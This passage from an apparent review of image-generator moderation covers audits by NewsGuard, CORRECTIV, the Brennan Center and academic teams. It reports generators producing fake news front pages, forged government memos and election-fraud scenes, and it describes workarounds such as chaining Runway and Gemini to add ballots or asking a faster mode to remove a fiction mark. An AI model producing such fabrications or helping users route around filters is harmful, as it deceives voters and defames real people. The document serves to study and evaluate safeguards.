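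Riccio and colleagues looked for such gaps more systematically. They sent 161 prompts, mostly for realistic portraits of people whom society may stigmatise, to five image models: Midjourney, DALL·E 3 (through Microsoft's Image Creator) and three from Stability AI. About 24% of the 805 attempts met some kind of moderation, which could be a refusal, a blurred picture or fewer pictures than usual.

Some refusals had no obvious basis in the written rules. Two of the five models blocked prompts for a person with severe acne, two blocked prompts for an obese person, and four refused prompts for a breastfeeding baby. All five refused every prompt containing "nude" or a related word, including one for museum visitors looking at a sculpture. This suggests that the models use a blocklist.

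None of the models that Riccio and colleagues tested refused to draw a mafia boss, a smuggler or an assassin, although four of the five companies whose rules the study compared prohibited illegal activity. The researchers treat this as inconsistent, especially since most of the models refused to draw a pole dancer. The comparison suggests a bias about which jobs are improper. But a portrait of a mafia boss may only show a man in a suit, so allowing it isn't strong evidence that the filters ignored crime.

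The results on politics are also hard to interpret. DALL·E 3 moderated 12 of the 13 political prompts, and the other models moderated none. Riccio and colleagues connect this with OpenAI's rules, the only ones that listed politics. But they tested DALL·E 3 through a service run by Microsoft, whose own rules didn't list politics. They also tried each prompt only once per model and didn't test deceptive requests. The study is therefore better evidence that what a filter blocks can differ from its published rules than of how much harm the filter misses.

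### Would a longer list solve it?

The obvious fix for a missing category is to add it, and this would have worked for violence in Stable Diffusion. For deception, suppose a company wants to block fake evidence for a single false claim, that officials in some town threw away ballots, and keeps adding entries until nobody can generate any.

| New entry | Honest uses it would also stop |
|---|---|
| Ballots in bins | An article about the false claim; a fact-checker's example of a fake; a film storyboard |
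| People or vans carrying ballot boxes | A guide for poll workers; a recruitment poster; a school lesson on how votes reach the count |
| Election staff working at night | A news feature on late counts; a thank-you card for staff; the cover of a novel |
| Boxes of paper outside a public building | A recycling campaign; an advertisement for office removals; a notice about shredding; a story about an archive |

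Four entries block 13 honest uses, and the last entry no longer relates to elections. The scenes become more ordinary with each step because almost any scene near a polling place can support the claim with the right caption, and the person making the claim needs only one scene that the list omits.

Almost all refusals would also be mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people a month request pictures of ballot boxes in transit and 50 of them want false evidence. An entry that blocked every such request would be wrong 99.5% of the time. All this work would deal with only one claim. A picture of a queue on a pavement is enough to support a rumour that a bank is failing, so the company would have to start again with a different set of everyday scenes.

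A more promising approach is to restrict how realistic pictures look instead of what they show. In October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, OpenAI announced that requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that may discourage voting, now produce cartoon-like illustrations. Drawings would still serve most of the 13 honest uses above, such as training guides and school lessons, but they rarely work as fabrications. Answering a harmless request with a drawing therefore does much less harm than refusing it, so the company can define the category more broadly.

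This measure still depends on a topic, because the system has to recognise that a request depicts interference. That is difficult when the request is for an ordinary queue outside a polling place. The measure also doesn't cover the bank example. OpenAI hasn't published what share of requests depicting interference the measure catches, or what share of harmless requests it turns into cartoons.

Listing would probably work better for forged documents and news branding. The name and layout of a fake front page falsely show the newspaper as its publisher, so part of the false claim is in the picture itself. A filter can recognise a well-known logo in a realistic page or broadcast without seeing any caption. Blocking such pictures would inconvenience satirists, media teachers and the outlet's own designers, but far fewer people need a realistic fake front page than a picture of a cardboard box.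 The filter still couldn't tell whether the newspaper had run the headline, but someone who wants a genuine front page can normally get it from the newspaper.

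## Tests of current generators with false news claims

Audits from the past year found that popular generators readily make fake front pages, along with invented election scenes and false statements by politicians.

NewsGuard, the Brennan Center for Justice (an American law and policy institute) and CORRECTIV (a German investigative newsroom) ran the main audits. They mostly asked generators, in plain language, for pictures of false claims that were already circulating. The results therefore mainly show whether a generator blocks such claims at all, and provide little evidence of how well its filter resists clever rewording.

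### Thirty claims, thirty pictures

Google released its image generator Nano Banana Pro on 20 November 2025. Thirteen days later, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) reported NewsGuard's test of it in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*. They chose 30 claims from NewsGuard's catalogue of proven falsehoods, five each on health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, global brands and Russian influence operations. All 30 had spread online that October or November.

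NewsGuard's analysts turned each claim into a short, standardised prompt. Nano Banana Pro made a convincing picture for every claim at the first attempt. It did so even for the nine claims that involved public figures, although Google Cloud now lists "celebrities" among the reasons its filter can block a Gemini image.

Thirty prompts is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the generator refused one such prompt in ten, it would accept 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. The result for public figures is less certain, because a generator that refused a quarter of such prompts would still accept nine in a row about 8% of the time.

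Many of the pictures could mislead without a caption. They included a Russian passport for Ukraine's president, a graph that appeared to show measles protecting against cancer, and news broadcasts with false on-screen headlines. The prompt already contained the claim, and the only information the filter lacked was that the claim was false.

Nano Banana Pro might have been able to find out that the claims were false. In three cases it added convincing details that weren't in the prompt, such as the name of a company's chief executive, and Chomnalez and Rubinson suspect that it had searched for more information. A system that can look up an executive's name could also look up whether the executive said the words in the picture. Such a check would take time, and it would have to allow for teachers and fact-checkers who want an example of a fake. It would also miss claims too new for anyone to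 have investigated, but NewsGuard had already debunked all 30 of the claims tested.

Google asked to see the images but didn't comment on them. NewsGuard had used the generator through the Gemini chatbot. When it asked Gemini about its safeguards, the reply mentioned guardrails against "knowingly generating demonstrably false or misleading information". The generator had accepted all 30 requests, which is a reason not to rely on a chatbot's description of its own rules.

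### Counterfeit news brands

In early August 2026, CORRECTIV published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, the four most used AI tools in Germany. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, the team tested eight false claims by requesting posts that looked as if they came from real news organisations. The claims ranged from the German chancellor's resignation to election fraud.

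ChatGPT produced almost all of the fakes, most of them immediately and the rest after simple workarounds. Its pictures were the most convincing. Gemini complied more directly, but its pictures had visible faults such as garbled text. Copilot imitated *Tagesschau*, Germany's main television news programme, and always added a small "AI-Generated" label. Meta AI made a picture in only one case and wouldn't include the false claim.

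Schäfer's *Fake News* likewise reports clear differences between the four systems. At the end of August, Sommerhalder's *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT* (2026) described similar research on Swiss news brands, which also found gaps mainly in ChatGPT.

In one of CORRECTIV's runs, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't help make a graphic that imitated a real news brand and presented an unsupported claim as fact, then made the graphic anyway. The chat model had apparently detected the problem, but its written refusal didn't stop the image generator. An audit that checked only the reply's text would have counted this run as a success for the filter.

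Four months later, NewsGuard tested whole front pages with false claims about European leaders, and published the results on 4 December in *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026). According to Wannenmacher's *Klingbeil und Epstein* (2026), an article for the Austrian fact-checking organisation Mimikama, the testers entered 18 debunked claims in two languages each, and ChatGPT Images 2.6 produced a fake front page for 33 of the 36 requests, or 92%.

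The 36 requests cover 18 claims, each in two languages, so they aren't all separate pieces of evidence. Only three requests failed, so at most one claim can have failed in both languages. At least 17 of the 18 claims therefore led to a fake front page in at least one language.

The testers asked for a realistic newspaper page without naming a newspaper, and the generator used the names of real ones, including the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Le Figaro* and the *Wall Street Journal*. One false claim was that the German politician Lars Klingbeil had visited Jeffrey Epstein's private island. The fake German page cited US Justice Department files as proof and included a photograph captioned as taken on the island. Wannenmacher compared the fake *Wall Street Journal* with the real edition of the same date, which had a snowy street in Nashville on its front page.

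ChatGPT warned the user not to share the fake *Wall Street Journal* page as a real report, but the warning came below the finished picture, so anyone who receives only the picture won't see it.

In CORRECTIV's test, ChatGPT copied *Tagesschau*, the tabloid *Bild* and CORRECTIV itself, but not the *New York Times* or the BBC. OpenAI didn't explain the difference. It may have blocked the names of some large English-language outlets but not the German ones.

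A list of blocked names would also have helped little in December, because the prompts didn't name any newspaper. OpenAI's image filter either didn't check the finished page for famous mastheads or allowed them.

### Election scenes

The Brennan Center tested the text and images that chatbots produce about elections. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the study, which Ahmed and colleagues ran between February and August 2026. They first gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and similar subjects. None of the chatbots endorsed the claims, even when the researchers pressed them.

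Wannenmacher (2026), in *KI-Modelle widersprechen Wahlmythen*, reports that researchers checked 220 chatbot answers and analysed 120 of them in more detail. They found at least one factual error in 32.5% of those 120, but the errors were in the details, and no answer supported a central false claim.

The second part covered pictures, video and audio, and every tool produced some convincing false content. This included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo on official-looking letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters.

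The companies had therefore prepared their products to reject a false claim in words but not to refuse a picture supporting it. One likely reason is that a chatbot has to take a position on whether a claim is true to answer a question about it. The system can draw someone at a drop box without taking such a position, and it may treat the request as ordinary creative work.

The safeguards also varied within a single product. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark saying it was fictional, and refused to remove the mark. The faster version removed it on request. Wannenmacher describes the opposite pattern, in which a model could refuse a request in its fast mode but make a similar picture in a creative or reasoning mode. A test of one mode therefore can't show that the whole product is safe. In September, Norden and Harris (2026) wrote in *The Second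 AI Election* that tests of six popular models had shown how easily people could get around the election safeguards.

The Brennan Center repeated its image prompts in October. Ahmed and Doyle reported on the 22nd that, of the companies behind the six generators, only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the first round, but now it consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Its fast version drew a cartoon of the Homeland Security memo, and its slower version refused to draw the memo.

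Two other tools had become more useful for deception. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on voting by mail that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Only Meta AI's change affected what the tool would draw, and it concerned a single document. This is weak support for the claim in Ahmed and Doyle's title that major models are "more willing than ever", but it shows that a tool may make an image in October that it refused to make in April.

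In August, Meta AI refused to put false claims under the names of news organisations, but in October it made a false government document. Both results could come from a filter that covers news organisations but not government documents.

During the Brennan Center's tests, Grok replied, "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." A chatbot can be wrong about its own safeguards, as Gemini's reply to NewsGuard showed, but Grok's answer is more believable because xAI's published rules don't specifically ban election content. It is also an unusually direct example of a harm that a company's list leaves out. Ahmed recommends that companies add election content to the subjects they treat with special caution.

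### Partial refusal

Some tools drew most of the requested scene but left out the incriminating detail without telling the user. When the Brennan Center's researchers asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway drew the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. The researchers then gave the picture to Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, which it did.

A partial refusal is weaker than a full one because the user keeps the picture. Runway had already produced the people, lighting and setting, which take most of the work in a convincing fabrication. Only one object was wrong, and a user could replace it with another AI tool or ordinary photo-editing software.

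Splitting the work between two services also hides it from both. The first service never draws a ballot. The second receives a finished scene and a short request to change an object, which may look harmless if its filter checks the request without the picture. A filter that checked both together, as OpenAI says its own does, would have a better chance of catching the misuse, although no company can see what a user did earlier on another company's site.

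In some cases the missing detail may not matter, because someone could post a picture of a person rummaging through a stack of envelopes and say that the envelopes contained ballots.

Turning the scene into a cartoon protects better than replacing an object, which leaves the user with a nearly finished fake photograph. The user would have to change everything in a cartoon to make it look like a photograph. ChatGPT's cartoons are therefore a real improvement, although they aren't refusals either.

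Partial refusal can give an honest user something useful where a full refusal would give nothing, and it doesn't tell a dishonest user which part of the request caused the problem. A full refusal by Runway might also have achieved little, since the user could have gone elsewhere and every tool in the study made convincing false content of some kind. Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may be the best answer in certain cases.

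Partial refusals also make audits harder to score. Suppose a service receives 20 prompts for images that support false news claims. It refuses six, draws eight in full and draws six without the key detail. Its block rate is 30%. Its bypass rate is 40% if only the complete images count, and 70% if the incomplete ones count too. The 70% figure is more realistic when the missing detail is easy to add.

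### Two October findings about ChatGPT

The Brennan Center found in October 2026 that ChatGPT had become safer. That same month, NewsGuard reported that OpenAI's new image generator conveyed false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The tests differed in several ways, so the findings may not conflict.

| | Brennan Center | NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 22 October | By 28 October |
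| System | ChatGPT, fast and slow versions | OpenAI's new image generator |
| Subject | Election fraud and official documents | Candidates |
| What the testers looked for | Realistic fakes | Pictures conveying a false claim |
| Result | Cartoons or refusals | False pictures in 80% of cases |

The most important difference is probably that OpenAI's new cartoon measure covers election interference, while NewsGuard asked for disparaging pictures of candidates. A picture of a candidate in an embarrassing situation that never occurred doesn't depict election interference, so the measure wouldn't necessarily apply.

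NewsGuard's December test fits this explanation. The cartoon measure had been in place for more than a month by then, yet ChatGPT still produced realistic front pages with false claims about European politicians. The measure seems to work on the subject it targets but to have little effect on related ones.

Timing may explain part of the difference too. OpenAI announced the measure only two weeks before the election, so any prompts NewsGuard ran before then would have been subject to the older rules. The two organisations may also have used different versions of the generator. Scoring matters as well, because a cartoon that conveys a false claim about a candidate could count as a failure for NewsGuard but not in a test for realistic fakes. Running one set of prompts on the same day and scoring the pictures both ways would show how much each difference contributes.

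In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2024 tests, ChatGPT Plus blocked images of candidates but allowed many voting scenes. By late 2026, OpenAI's voting scenes came out as cartoons, while pictures of candidates got through. If the subject of the image is the main reason for these results, OpenAI's weak point has moved from voting scenes to candidates.

Columbia Journalism Review noted that ChatGPT's generator would show JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York at a protest, after OpenAI loosened its rules on images earlier in 2025. Once a service allows pictures of politicians, its filter has to detect which ones are false or compromising, which is much harder than recognising a name or a face to block them all.

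In 2024, NewsGuard tried 20 prompts based on false news claims on three generators. Grok made pictures that could support the claim in 16 cases, Midjourney in nine and OpenAI's DALL·E in two. DALL·E's rate of 10% is far below the 80% and 92% that NewsGuard found for OpenAI in late 2026. With only 20 prompts, its true rate could have been nearly 30%, but that is still much lower. The prompts were different, so the figures don't measure the increase exactly. Better picture quality alone can't explain it, because DALL·E was already capable of drawing a misleading scene.

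The 80% also shows a different failure from the one Grok described. At least some of NewsGuard's pictures probably fell within OpenAI's existing categories, but the filter didn't catch them.

### Small samples and interested testers

The audits measured different things, so their results can't be averaged.

| Audit | Published | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, false news claims | 2024 | Grok | 16 of 20 |
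| | | Midjourney | 9 of 20 |
| | | DALL·E | 2 of 20 |
| Chomnalez and Rubinson, false news claims | December 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | 30 of 30 |
| CORRECTIV, posts imitating news brands | August 2026 | ChatGPT | Almost all |
| | | Meta AI | One picture, without the false claim |
| Brennan Center, election fakes | August 2026 | All tools tested | At least some fakes from each |
| NewsGuard, midterm candidates | October 2026 | OpenAI's new generator | 80% |
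| NewsGuard, newspaper front pages | December 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.6 | 33 of 36 |

NewsGuard tested only five claims on each of six subjects in December 2025. A generator that refused a third of health claims would still accept five in a row about 13% of the time, so the test can't show that Nano Banana Pro was equally permissive on every subject. CORRECTIV's eight claims are enough to distinguish ChatGPT from Meta AI, but too few to rank systems with similar results. CORRECTIV warned that other prompts or outlets could give different results.

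Chomnalez and Rubinson also chose prompts that were likely to expose a problem, using only claims that a picture could plausibly support. This is reasonable in a safety test, but 100% is therefore not the share of all false claims that Nano Banana Pro would illustrate, and certainly not the share of its everyday pictures that mislead anyone.

NewsGuard draws its claims from falsehoods that people have actually spread, whether or not a company has a category for them. This makes its catalogue a better starting point for estimating coverage than the companies' own tests. However, NewsGuard chose to use five claims per subject, so the mix doesn't reflect how often people request each kind of fake.

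A more serious weakness is that none of the published results includes a matching set of harmless requests. Meta AI did best in CORRECTIV's test, but it might also refuse a journalism teacher who wants a sample news graphic with a true headline. Adding 30 harmless requests on the same subjects would take little work and would show whether a low failure rate came from accurate filtering or over-blocking.

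NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, because AI companies that do badly in its audits are possible customers. The website that hosts its *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker* advertises services called "NewsGuard for AI" and "FAILSafe for AI", as well as the catalogue of false claims from which NewsGuard draws its test prompts.

This conflict of interest is a reason to examine how NewsGuard selects prompts and judges pictures, but not to dismiss its findings. NewsGuard published examples of the pictures, so readers can judge whether they are convincing. The Brennan Center and CORRECTIV also got convincing fakes from popular tools with their own prompts. The conflict matters more for the proposed remedy. The catalogue of known falsehoods would have helped with all 30 claims in the Nano Banana Pro test because they came from it, so the test can't show how well the catalogue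 would work on new claims.

### Do the pictures affect elections?

An audit of a generator can't show that its pictures change anyone's vote. The researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in July 2025 that people have overestimated AI's effect on elections. They say that people's political views are hard to change by any method, and that false content was already plentiful before AI made it cheaper. People have limited attention, and those who consume a lot of false content tend to be looking for it, so making more of it doesn't mean that many more people will see it or believe it.

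The 2024 US election gives this argument some support. PolitiFact found that many of the misleading pictures and videos that went viral were genuine material deceptively edited without AI. Prominent politicians could also spread a false claim without fabricated pictures, by repeating it. Donald Trump repeatedly said that immigrants were being brought into the country to vote, and by October more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting.

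People have used AI more in campaigns since Simon and Altay wrote. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material in the midterm campaign, most of which had no disclosure for voters. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms by 26 October, not all of them necessarily made with AI.

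These figures show how often AI-generated material was used, not what effect it had. An advertisement can contain AI-generated material without deceiving anyone, and a false claim can appear hundreds of times without changing a vote. As Wannenmacher points out, NewsGuard's front-page test didn't measure effect either, because it didn't track what people outside the test saw or believed. The newer evidence doesn't refute Simon and Altay's main point.

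Their argument is weaker for counterfeit news brands. Most people resist anonymous fabrications partly because they rely on sources they already know, and a fake front page borrows the reputation of such a source. In *Russische Medienfälschungen*, an article about Russian campaigns, Wannenmacher (2026) reports that NewsGuard has counted 906 fake reports in the names of real news organisations. One was an invented article attributed to the French magazine *Le Point*. Three days later, according to NewsGuard, Google's AI search summary presented its claim as true, which might convince even readers who distrust random posts.

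In late July 2026, a fake report branded as the German news program *Tagesschau* spread on four large social networks, claiming a Russian link to an attack on a Berlin parade. Notebookcheck says it was apparently made with ChatGPT. Two weeks earlier, a fake report about Benjamin Netanyahu had also used the *Tagesschau* brand. It is unknown how many people believed either report.

Other harms don't depend on the result of an election. A fake front page that connects a politician with Epstein's island harms the politician even if no voter changes sides. A chief executive who is falsely shown to have insulted half of the company's customers is also harmed. A false report can alarm people after an attack or lead someone to refuse a vaccine. Simon and Altay's argument concerns elections, so it doesn't show that these harms are small.

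If a typical election fabrication has little effect, blocking it prevents little harm, and refusing ordinary political cartoons, posters and news illustrations becomes harder to justify. That would favour narrow measures against the most damaging fakes, such as counterfeit news pages and forged official documents, over a ban on political subjects. The audits suggest that companies haven't yet managed even these narrow measures. OpenAI came closest with its cartoons of election fraud, but six weeks later its generator was still putting false stories under the names of real newspapers.

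## Why the same request is blocked one week and allowed the next

Some tools responded differently when Ahmed and Doyle reran the Brennan Center's spring prompts in October 2026. Two rounds of testing can show that a service has changed, but not when it changed or how much its answers vary from week to week. Greene and colleagues' 2024 US election audit is much better evidence on both, because they sent the same prompts to three services every week.

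### The same 400 prompts for 18 weeks

Greene and colleagues collected headlines from 31 news sites, both reliable and unreliable, between May and July 2024. They used 25 headlines for each of eight politicians. Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris and Tim Walz were on the presidential tickets, and the other four were Joe Biden, Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear. Three of the less famous politicians didn't have enough headlines, so the team made the missing 54 by putting those politicians' names into headlines about Harris.

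OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned each headline into a description of a photograph and closely paraphrased that description, producing 200 pairs of prompts. The team sent all 400 prompts to the services through their APIs each week from 4 August to 30 November.

| | OpenAI | Stability AI | StarryAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Refused | 1,227 (17%) | 1,063 (15%) | 0 |
| Weekly block rate | Mostly 15–20% | Almost zero, then about 64% for four weeks | 0% |
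| Prompts refused every week | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Only three prompts were refused in every one of the 18 weeks. OpenAI refused one that described Harris staging a coup against Biden. Stability AI refused two that mentioned sex or sexual harassment, so a filter for sexual content probably caught them and worked the same way throughout. Almost no other refusals lasted, for reasons that differed between the companies.

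### Four strict weeks at Stability AI

Until late October, Stability AI refused about three of the 400 prompts each week. Two weeks before the election, its block rate jumped from less than 1% to roughly 64%. It stayed high until two weeks after the election, then fell again. About 98% of all its refusals came in those four weeks.

Greene and colleagues found no announcement of a policy change. The company most likely added candidates' names to a blocklist temporarily. During the increase in refusals, it refused 96% of prompts about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of prompts about the other four politicians. Some prompts in the second group also named a candidate, such as one about Kelly criticising Trump, so a blocklist of candidates' names would have caught those too. Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content*, a summary of the study by the researchers' own school,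 describes one of the services as blocking prompts by name.

The written rules may not have changed. WHDH's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds* reported in March 2024 that all the companies in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, including Stability AI, had some rule against misleading people. Stability AI could have started enforcing an old rule much more strictly. Midjourney was more open about its election measure. Its founder told users in March that it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit", according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS.

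A temporary ban before an election covers the period when fact-checkers have the least time to correct a fabrication, and honest users lose the service for only a few weeks. But a ban that starts in late October doesn't stop people from using pictures they made in September and saved. Keeping the ban secret helps little, since anyone who tries a candidate's name will get a refusal, and it mostly leaves honest users wondering why their prompts have stopped working.

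Stability AI had almost no restrictions on politicians in mid-October and some of the strictest shortly afterwards, so the study's average of 15% doesn't describe it in any week.

### OpenAI's changing refusals

OpenAI refused a fairly steady share of prompts each week, but the prompts it refused kept changing. Of those refused at least once over the 18 weeks, the largest group was refused only once, and about 82% were refused in fewer than half the weeks.

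Paraphrasing a prompt often changed the result too. Greene and colleagues write that when OpenAI refused one version of a prompt, it refused the other only 25% of the time, compared with 96% at Stability AI. Their other figures show that these percentages have a slightly different meaning. Of the pairs in which OpenAI refused at least one version, it refused both in 25%. With 200 pairs a week for 18 weeks, that works out as follows:

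| OpenAI's decision | Pairs of prompts |
|---|---|
| Refused both versions | About 245 |
| Refused only one | About 736 |
| Accepted both | About 2,619 |

These counts add up to the 1,227 refusals and match the 80% of pairs in which both versions got the same decision. So when OpenAI refused a prompt, it also refused the paraphrase about 40% of the time, not 25%. That is still low for two descriptions of the same scene, but it is well above the overall refusal rate of 17%, so the refusals weren't purely random.

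The study's comparison between companies also needs to be corrected for chance overlap. Of the requests that OpenAI or Stability AI refused, both refused about 10%. That is about 2.9% of all requests, compared with the 2.5% or so expected if each company had chosen its refusals without regard to the subject. A refusal by one company therefore barely helped predict whether the other would refuse. The Tow Center's test in October 2025 found a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. Taylor Swift was the only one of fifteen public figures that Meta AI refused to depict, while Gemini allowed realistic pictures of her, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

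Greene and colleagues suspect that prompt rewriting caused much of OpenAI's inconsistency. A language model can rewrite the same prompt differently each time, so a filter that runs after the rewriting may receive different text each week. The researchers couldn't check this directly because OpenAI returned the rewritten text only for requests it accepted.

### Similar block rates, different pictures

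OpenAI and Stability AI blocked about the same share of prompts, but OpenAI also removed the politician's name from nearly every prompt it accepted. The other two services showed no sign of doing so.

| Service | Refused | Accepted without the name | Accepted with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17% | 82% | 1% |
| Stability AI | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| StarryAI | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Even the 1% overstates how many rewritten prompts still asked for the right person, because most of those prompts used "Vance" as another man's first name. Greene and colleagues concluded that rewriting effectively limited the service's usefulness for political deepfakes, even though the block rate was only 17%. They checked the text rather than the pictures, so a few of the anonymous politicians may still have looked like real ones.

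An automatic comparison of the prompts would also have missed the effect. The average cosine similarity between the original and rewritten prompts was at least 0.92 every week, because the setting, mood and action stayed much the same. The name was usually the most important part of the request, but it was only a small part of the text.

Rewriting prompts can also over-block. A user with a legitimate reason to request a picture of a politician gets a picture of a stranger instead, and refusal counts don't include this failure.

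### What 250,000 rejections can't show

A few days after the election, OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz in the month before election day. That is more than 8,000 a day, so demand for such pictures was high and the safeguard had some effect.

The number doesn't show how well the safeguard worked, because OpenAI didn't say how many requests there were in total. If ChatGPT refused 90% of them, there were about 280,000 requests, and roughly 28,000 were not refused. If it refused only 17%, as the programming interface did in Greene and colleagues' study, there were about 1.5 million, and more than 1.2 million went through. Many of those might have produced a picture of somebody else, but the count doesn't include the results.

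The total also counts requests instead of people, so one person who tried ten wordings could account for ten rejections. It counts a joke birthday card the same as a fake photograph of an arrest. It would rise if more people wanted to deceive voters, but also if the filter began refusing more harmless requests. It also leaves out voting scenes without a politician, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found to be ChatGPT's main weakness that year.

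A more useful report would give the number of requests for each politician, the share that produced a recognisable picture, and the results of a manual check of a random sample of refusals.

### Thresholds and chance

A small random change can reverse a decision when a prompt's score is close to the filter's threshold. Suppose that rewriting moves a prompt's score up or down a little each time, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chance of a refusal then depends on the prompt's average score and the threshold:

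| Average score | Refused with threshold 0.50 | Refused with threshold 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.46 | 21% | 58% |
| 0.60 | 98% | 99.9% |

The middle prompt gets a different answer from week to week even if nobody changes the filter. Lowering the threshold slightly nearly triples that prompt's chance of being refused but hardly affects the other two. A company can make this change without rewriting its policy, but it will look like a new rule to users with borderline requests.

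Image filters add more variation, because the same prompt can produce one picture that passes the filter and another that fails.

A filter that refuses a prompt 90% of the time has only a 15% chance of refusing it 18 times in a row. Greene and colleagues' finding that OpenAI refused only one prompt in all 18 weeks is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. The 82% that it refused in fewer than half the weeks are stronger evidence.

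An auditor who sends enough prompts can usually tell chance variation from a change in the rules. At a block rate of 17%, chance alone would typically move the weekly rate for 400 prompts by about two percentage points in either direction. OpenAI's range of 15–20% fits chance variation well. Stability AI's jump from under 1% to 64% is far too large to be chance.

A few prompts aren't enough to show that a filter's rules have changed. A reporter for NPR (2024) found that X's image generator would show people holding guns on a Thursday, refused to on the Friday and would do so again several days later. The reporter thought the rules were "changing on the fly". They may have been, but a filter with an unchanged threshold could also produce that sequence. Sending each prompt 20 times a day would have helped to show which explanation was right.

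### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Some changes since the 2024 election have been public. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator on 25 March 2025, it dropped its general ban on pictures of public figures. Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation* quotes the company's explanation that its DALL·E models had used technical measures "intended to prevent any images of a public figure". The new policy let public figures ask OpenAI to block pictures of them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* also reported.

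Letting people opt out of being depicted makes the rules harder to test from outside. If ChatGPT draws one senator but refuses to draw another, the second may have opted out, or the filter may have reacted to something else in the prompt. ChatGPT can also start refusing to draw someone on the day they opt out, even though the general policy hasn't changed.

OpenAI's gradual launch of the new generator caused another kind of inconsistency. Willison noted that some ChatGPT users still had DALL·E, and that nothing on the screen showed which generator had made a picture. Two people could therefore send the same request on the same day and fall under opposite rules.

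OpenAI's cartoon measure against election interference, announced on 20 October 2026, went in the other direction. A test that counts only refusals could give the same result before and after that date, because the user gets a picture either way.

xAI's restrictions on Grok show how long it can take for an announced rule to have an effect, and how unevenly it can apply. On 9 January 2026, after widespread condemnation of sexualised pictures of real women and children, xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers (Nolan (2026) reported the change the same day). But the limit covered only pictures made directly on X, and anyone could still use the separate Grok app, according to TechSpot.

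On 14 January, X's safety team announced a stronger measure, saying in a statement quoted by DW that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X would also stop users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal, so the same request could fail in one country and succeed in another. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the editing ban wasn't yet working.

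Nine Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, asking for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Independent gives the results:

| Dates | Requests | Sexualised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

Reuters couldn't determine why the rate was lower in the second round. xAI may have tightened the filter, but with so few requests, chance could also explain the drop. The chatbot still complied with two thirds of the requests two weeks after the announcement. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reports that Grok's public account on X had meanwhile stopped producing sexualised pictures on the same scale. Testing only the public account would have made the new rule look far more effective than it was.

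### One generator, several filters

Companies often run the same image model behind different filters. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, DALL·E 3 refused harmless prompts nearly three times as often in ChatGPT as through the programming interface. In ChatGPT, the chat model can also decline a request.

OpenAI's count of rejections and Greene and colleagues' block rate are inconsistent because the count comes from ChatGPT and the block rate from the API. OpenAI said in 2024 that DALL·E had safeguards to decline requests for images of real people, but the API accepted most such requests and removed the name.

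Speed settings can matter as much. In the Brennan Center's test, only the faster version of ChatGPT left a fake government memo unmarked. The slower version may have more time to reason about what a picture is for, or OpenAI may have given the two versions different instructions.

### What an audit result covers

An audit result applies only to one version of a generator, on one date, through one access route. The auditor needs to record these details, along with the country, the type of account, any speed or moderation setting and the number of tries per prompt, because others can't interpret or repeat a test reported only as "ChatGPT refused the request."

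Repeated tries matter most for claims about a single prompt. If a service accepts a prompt ten times in a row, it might still refuse that prompt as often as a quarter of the time. For estimating an overall block rate, testing more prompts is usually better than repeating a few, since one prompt can be unusual in ways that repetition doesn't reveal. To measure change over time, an auditor needs to use the same prompts on each date, preferably trying each one several times to see how much the answers vary within a single day.

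Fixed prompts eventually go out of date. By November 2024, the headlines in Greene and colleagues' test were at least three months old. The researchers suggest regularly replacing old headlines with new ones on similar topics. If auditors also kept some of the original prompts, they could tell whether results changed because of the filter or because of the news.

A service can change during an audit. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of written answers to voters' questions, found that Google's AI replaced summaries with lists of links from around 2 February 2026, partway through the test. The change was uneven and seemed to affect election questions more than others. An average over the whole period would have combined results from two different products, as the 15% figure for Stability AI does.

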